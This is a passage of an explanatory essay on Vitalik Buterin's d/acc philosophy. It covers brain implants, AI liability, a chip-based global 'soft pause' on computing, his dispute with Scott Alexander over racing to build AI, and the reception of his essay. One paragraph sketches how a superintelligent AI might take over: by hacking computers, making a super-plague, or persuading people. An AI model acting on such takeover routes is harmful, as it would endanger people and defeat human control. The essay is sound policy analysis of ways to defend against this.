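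But a faster connection does not make the brain faster. If the AI thinks a thousand times as fast, it does nearly 17 hours of thinking in the minute its human partner spends on a question. By Buterin's argument about *Star Trek*, a rival that doesn't wait for the human will win. Uploading might remove the difference in speed, but it would have to arrive before superintelligence does, and whoever broke into the computer running the upload could copy or alter the person.

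Many people would also object on the principle "first do no harm". A doctor who puts a device into a healthy brain exposes a particular patient to a definite risk, and the step may be irreversible. Buterin accepts that his path requires a change of attitude, because people now tend to regard technology that touches the body as dangerous and technology outside it as safe. He thinks superintelligence reverses this, because an independent AI could do far more damage than an implant. That is a fair reply if the implant reduces the danger from independent AI. If companies build both, patients take on the risk of the implant and still face the danger from independent AI.

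Brain implants could make dictatorship worse, since they may eventually read and write thoughts. Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development, rather than companies with secret designs, but he acknowledges in *d/acc* that most of the leading projects are proprietary. Merging with AI is the only one of his paths that tries to keep humans from becoming pets, but it is also the slowest and depends on open-source developers, who were not leading the field.

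### Liability and a pause button

Brain implants, like the defensive projects, may take too long if superintelligence is only a few years away. In January 2025, Buterin conceded in *d/acc* that his original essay had included only a vague appeal not to build dangerous forms of superintelligence. He then considered what laws he would support if only about five years remained before superintelligence.

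Buterin was wary of rules that fit only the technology of the moment. SB-1047, a California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a strong model for $6 million. He also thought that armies were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from any safety law.

His first proposal was legal liability, which would let victims sue over harm done by an AI. He would hold users responsible first, because they decide what an AI is for and, if liable, would demand systems they can control. That demand would support his plan for tools that extend human thinking. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would also consider letting victims sue the companies that develop or provide AI. He was especially interested in making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment,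 which would give owners of computers and biology labs a reason to secure them.

Liability works best for harms that a defendant can pay for, and it could not be enforced after human extinction. If a company worth $1 billion has an AI with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and its incentive to prevent the damage is a thousandth of what it should be.

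Buterin proposed a global "soft pause" for a situation that called for something "more 'muscular' than liability rules" (quoted in Bitcoinist). Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years to give people time to prepare. They would do this in a critical period, for example if an AI close to superintelligence began to do things that could lead to disaster.

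In the more advanced version, manufacturers would put a security chip into industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them non-military, each provided a signature every week. Any one of them could stop the machines by refusing to sign. Because the signatures would not be tied to particular machines, the three bodies could not keep one country's computers running while shutting down another's. Buterin hoped this would make it hard for armies to get exemptions.

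One critic, in an exchange reported by Coinlive, called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. The critic has a point, since a country that makes its own chips could leave out the security device and turn away inspectors. The plan still concentrates less power than a single global project. Its three bodies could halt AI, but the signatures alone would not let them use it to rule anyone.

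Buterin regarded both measures as stopgaps. He thought a laptop could probably do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the pause would be useful only if people spent it building defenses. He also rejected a plan from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to gain a decisive lead and then make China sign an agreement limiting its hardware. Buterin wrote that if there must be limits, they should apply equally to everyone.

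### Plan C

The same disagreement came back in the fall of 2026, this time between Buterin and one of his heroes, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had published a post called "Against SURA". SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his term for the view that a company or country worried about AI must stop building it even if its rivals continue, and that worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz quotes this definition and summarizes the case against SURA in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026).

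Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause. He thinks it will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C, his name for what happens without a pause. In that case, he wants the leading companies to be those that take alignment (making an AI's goals fit human values) seriously. They would use their lead over less careful rivals to pause together, work on alignment and release their AI at the last possible moment. If the careful companies and employees drop out early, people who care less will take the lead. Alexander even thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

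On November 28, Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C is "functionally" the same as a nationalist race for AI. He compares Alexander's careful language with a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds the same reasoning in both: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must build it before the bad guys do. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

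Buterin bases the moral part of his argument on an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s, which distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people, while honest debate is asymmetric because it favors whoever is right. Racing to build AI is symmetric because it works for anyone who is fast enough, and everyone in the race can believe they are the good side. Buterin thinks both sides in most human conflicts have good reason to feel justified, so a rule that lets the righteous seize an advantage leads to ruin when everyone follows it.

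Alexander answered that he also prefers bargains that benefit both sides. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as accepting some risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on a pause. But if bargaining fails, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender, just as he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government and a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. A government that had stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too.

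The word "functionally" is accurate for the early stage of Plan C, because a careful company and a nationalist one do the same thing until the pause begins. But it omits that Plan C is a fallback and that the companies intend to pause. How much that intention matters depends on the size of their lead. If alignment takes two years and the lead is six months, they will have to choose between releasing an AI they know is unfinished and letting a rival go first.

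Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else follows. This weakens Alexander's argument, since a company could stop alone to test whether its rivals will follow, without leaving the race for good. It would still lose part of its lead while it waited.

Buterin would instead spread control of AI more widely. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each would come to see the others as threats. He proposes a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, among different countries so that no organization held them all. He supports SURA as one option for employees who think their work is too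 dangerous, along with moving to purely beneficial projects or quietly leaving the field.

He also sympathizes with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their model weights for anyone to use. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes his position as combining such public models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. These measures would make it harder for one company or country to dominate, but they conflict when a model is dangerous. Countries that each hold part of a model can refuse to run it, but nobody can take back weights that a laboratory has already published. A pause that exempts consumer hardware would not stop people from running any model small enough to fit on it.

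## How the crypto, technology and AI safety communities responded

Three years before his dispute with Alexander, Buterin hoped to give accelerationists and people who fear AI a position they could share. At the top of "My techno-optimism", he thanks likely critics from both sides for commenting on a draft. Those worried about AI included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety. On the other side were Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about how to speed up growth. Buterin doesn't say what any of them thought, and commenting on a draft doesn't imply endorsing it.

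Near the end of the essay, Buterin tells several groups that d/acc is close to what they already believe. He tells e/acc supporters that it is "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective. He tells effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom fear AI, that it is their own idea of differential technology development with more stress on democracy. He offers public health advocates common ground with technologists, and blockchain supporters a larger purpose than criticizing banks. People readily approve of a position that resembles their own, so these groups' approval is little evidence of what they would do when their aims conflict.

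Buterin also wanted to give developers something to work on. Political arguments usually aim to change laws, he told 80,000 Hours, but ideas can also directly change what people want to build. He thinks many people in AI are far from pure profit-seekers and want to save the world, and especially to be the ones who save it. He thought he could do more by asking them what they ought to accelerate than by arguing over whether AI as a whole should go faster or slower.

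### AI safety readers

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted excerpts of the essay there the next day. He agreed with much of it but had conflicting feelings about trying to create social movements and ideologies like this one (Habryka, 2023). The nonprofit Center for AI Safety was warmer in its newsletter, *AISN #27* (2023). It summarized the essay under a heading about regulation being "no panacea", raised no objections, and recommended it to people worried about catastrophic risks as a thoughtful view of which technologies would keep civilization safe.

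The most detailed response from this side, apart from Nielsen's notes, came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news. In *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik*, Mowshowitz (2023) called the essay the bright spot of a brutal two weeks in which people on all sides had become more hostile. He was "essentially fully on board" with its approach to technologies other than AI. On AI, he thought Buterin had stated the problem very well but had not solved it. In his view, the ten-year delay that won Buterin's polls, for instance, would only postpone the choice.

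Mowshowitz mainly asked how people would collectively choose to build AI that complements humans when competition rewards AI that replaces them, especially without coercion. This is a weakness in the coalition because Buterin's reluctance to hand power to a central authority made d/acc attractive to accelerationists, but such an authority is also the most obvious means of enforcing the choice. Mowshowitz still thought the essay gave good advice to a single company. Instead of stopping work entirely, the company could develop useful tools that do not push toward human-level AI.

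### Technology writers and the crypto press

Nielsen criticized many particular claims but judged the essay favorably overall. He thought it showed what it means to take differential technology development seriously, and he liked that it was not a "totalizing vision". By this he meant that Buterin uses markets without worshipping them and cares about safety and fairness without making either the only goal. Nielsen also grouped d/acc with e/acc, effective altruism and progress studies, and regards all four as versions of technocratic capitalism. Under any of them, people may benefit enormously from technology and still experience it as something that others do to them, though he thought Buterin's version was less prone to this.

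In the Fortune article *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, Roberts (2023) praised Buterin's manner as much as his ideas. He contrasted Buterin's empathy and lack of ego with the "shrill us-versus-them tone" of Andreessen and other investors, and wrote that Buterin has no contempt for people who disagree with him. Buterin's manner may explain why opponents were willing to read 10,000 words by him, though it has no bearing on whether his argument is right.

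The cryptocurrency outlet Unchained welcomed Buterin back after a market boom in which fraudsters such as Sam Bankman-Fried had received most of the attention. Its writer regarded effective altruism and e/acc as two branches of one Silicon Valley ideology, both ending in authoritarianism, and d/acc as a rebranding of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism. Buterin later described the idea in similar terms in *d/acc*, as an extension of crypto's underlying values, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology.

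Unchained also praised Buterin for giving "short shrift" to science-fiction fantasies of destructive AI, but the Center for AI Safety had correctly told its readers that Buterin considers AI an existential threat, unlike most technologies. Both publications approved of the essay, partly because Unchained played down the part that the Center cared about most.

### Did both camps find it reasonable?

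Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, said that the essay had won praise from two opposing camps. He thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns about extinction, had ever retweeted approvingly. The summary published with the interview made the stronger claim that both camps agreed the essay was basically reasonable.

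There is some evidence for this beyond the retweets. According to Mowshowitz, Andreessen called the essay "self-recommending" and linked to Nielsen's notes on it, and the economist Tyler Cowen recommended it. But Cowen uses "self-recommending" for work whose author is reason enough to recommend it, so Andreessen could use the term without accepting any of the essay's arguments. His praise doesn't show that he had changed his mind about existential risk, which he had listed among his enemies six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz suspected that accelerationists needed only the "acc" in the name and Buterin's credentials to approve of the essay. A LessWrong commenter argued, more admiringly, that Buterin had succeeded where Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not, because accelerationists respect him and he largely shares their dreams.

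Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos, later debated Buterin on a podcast run by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents e/acc and d/acc as competing visions and includes a segment on "the core disagreement". The two men discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether AI should slow down, and how open source and local AI might spread power. The firm hosted Buterin again in May 2026 for Buterin, Dew and Pande's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation about "sanctuary technology", or systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than the summary's, which is that prominent people on both sides praised the essay and kept talking to Buterin, while e/acc's founder continued to defend a rival position.

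Buterin thinks the essay was welcomed because he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that efforts to prevent this will create a totalitarian world government. He and Wiblin suspected that arguments about the technical risk of AI often hide a disagreement about whether to trust authority. Wiblin traced his trust to growing up in Australia, where the people in charge made mistakes but meant well. Buterin replied that he is from "Mother Russia" and that distrust of authority extends far beyond American libertarians. He said people might accept their own government running the world, but not a major government picked at random.

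Wiblin also offered a cynic's explanation, that everyone liked the essay because it didn't choose a side. In it, Buterin tells technology enthusiasts that they are right about technology and worriers that they may be right about AI, but he doesn't say which consideration should decide policy. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension and that people can choose better things to build without settling the question of speed. This is a good answer for an engineer deciding where to work, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to allow the next training run.

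Two readers could agree with Buterin that AI is an exception and still want opposite policies, because the policy also depends on how likely they think disaster is. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10 percent in 2023 and at 8 or 9 percent by the time of the interview. Wiblin, whose figure was similar, called this almost the most inconvenient number to have. He would speed up if the chance were one in a thousand and demand a massive change of course if it were one in two, but he found it unclear what to do in between.

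### Complaints about d/acc as a banner

A commenter on Habryka's post asked how people could unite behind a 10,000-word manifesto that seemed to be a collection of one man's assorted beliefs. As a test, the commenter proposed that several readers each summarize d/acc in a paragraph without seeing the others' summaries.

Three published descriptions of d/acc shared a core idea, protection without a central authority, but differed on what else it included. The Center for AI Safety described defensive technologies for a decentralized society, while Unchained put decentralization and democratic decisions first. The wallet company imToken said the "d" stood for defense, decentralization and democracy, leaving out "differential".

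In January 2025 Buterin tightened the definition in *d/acc* by describing what happens when people drop one part of the idea:

- Decentralized acceleration without defense is a decentralized e/acc. Some of the people who pursue it even call themselves d/acc while saying openly that they focus on "OFFENSE".
- Defense without decentralization relies on a center that may itself be the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.
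- Decentralized defense without acceleration means holding technology back. He grants that this sometimes works for a while, as with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but expects whoever cheats most to get ahead.

This is clearer than the original essay, although the people who prefer offense show how little control Buterin has over the name. Nielsen noticed the risk at the start, observing that every vision that survives has a good label and that such labels tend to attract tribes, which are often bad for clear thinking.

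Another LessWrong commenter complained that the banner leaves out people who think the world must slow or pause dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. The person who had praised Buterin for seeking a common banner replied that the attempt was worthwhile, but did not claim it had succeeded.

Buterin came to regard this as the most persuasive objection to his essay, because superintelligence might arrive before his defensive projects were ready. He proposed liability and a soft pause, and argued that d/acc is relevant to AI risk even if superintelligence arrives soon. An AI trying to take over might break into computers, create a super-plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber defense, biological defense and info defense each make one of these harder. This gives people who favor a pause a reason to support d/acc too, but doesn't show that d/acc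 would be enough.

### From an essay to events and programs

The first major d/acc event took place in November 2024 at Devcon, Ethereum's conference for developers. *d/acc Discovery Day*, the plan for the event, lists Buterin and Vincent Weisser, another of the essay's draft readers, among four organizers. The event's themes included cryptography, pandemic prevention, brain technology, longevity and decentralized AI. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined Dourado and the economist Robin Hanson for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024). In *the d/acc conference was great*, Chen describes a conference at about the same time where people demonstrated a Covid detector and home-made semiconductors, and Chen used a microscope to etch valleys into a microchip.

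Buterin thought the best result of the Devcon day was that people from very different fields took a real interest in one another's work. He thought this coalition-building was enough on its own to show the value of d/acc. But he had helped organize the event, and its audience had chosen to attend an Ethereum conference. Bringing biologists and cryptographers together is also easier than reconciling people who want to pause AI with people who want to race ahead, the division Buterin had hoped to bridge with the essay.

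The clearest example of new activity prompted by the essay is def/acc, a program that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First opened in 2024. The incubator's co-founder Matt Clifford, who co-led Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Companies it invested in then received 12 weeks of help raising more money.

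But a startup has to earn money, and Buterin acknowledges in *d/acc* that avoiding central control undermines many ordinary business models. He therefore wants better ways to fund public goods, and his latest proposal is deep funding. It is based on the observation that people judge large questions badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer smaller questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. If they decide that A contributed three times as much as B, A gets three times B's share of the money that flows back from C. Jurors answer only a random sample of these questions. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates the rest, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

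Smaller groups have adopted the name too. The d/acc research group runs a project called "critical d/acc", on the premise that questioning the idea's categories will strengthen its core. Two hosts named Hunter and Sam started In The Clouds, which they call the first d/acc podcast.

### The progress Buterin listed

In January 2025 Buterin reported that work on d/acc was "bearing fruit". He cited open-source vaccines, growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air, Community Notes, and a breakout year for prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also cited zero-knowledge proofs and Openwater's open-source imaging tools, which could help treat disease and connect brains to computers.

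Little of this began with d/acc. Community Notes, Zupass and Balvi's vaccine funding all existed before the essay. The essay gave them a shared name and, according to Buterin, made people in these fields increasingly aware of one another's work. That may attract money and talent later, but the list can't show that any of these projects would have done worse without the essay.

At Devcon, Sankaran (2024) argued in *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives* that effective vaccines against diseases such as hepatitis C and tuberculosis would greatly reduce the millions of deaths those diseases cause. His company, PopVax, later used AI to design an open-source Covid vaccine with Balvi's support. When the vaccine passed a production milestone in 2026, Buterin announced that the d/acc roadmap "is shipping", as Live Bitcoin News reported in *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID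 Vaccine Push*. The vaccine was then headed for clinical trials in Australia, so its effectiveness in people was still unknown.

The cryptographic items on the list have had security problems. Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin: Ethereum Validator Crypto No Longer Comfortably Safe* that the Ethereum Foundation declared BN254 insecure in December 2026. BN254 is a mathematical curve on which many of Ethereum's zero-knowledge proofs depend. The foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a service that uses such proofs to hide who is paying whom, to withdraw their money. Buterin added that the cryptography used by Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, was no longer comfortably safe either.
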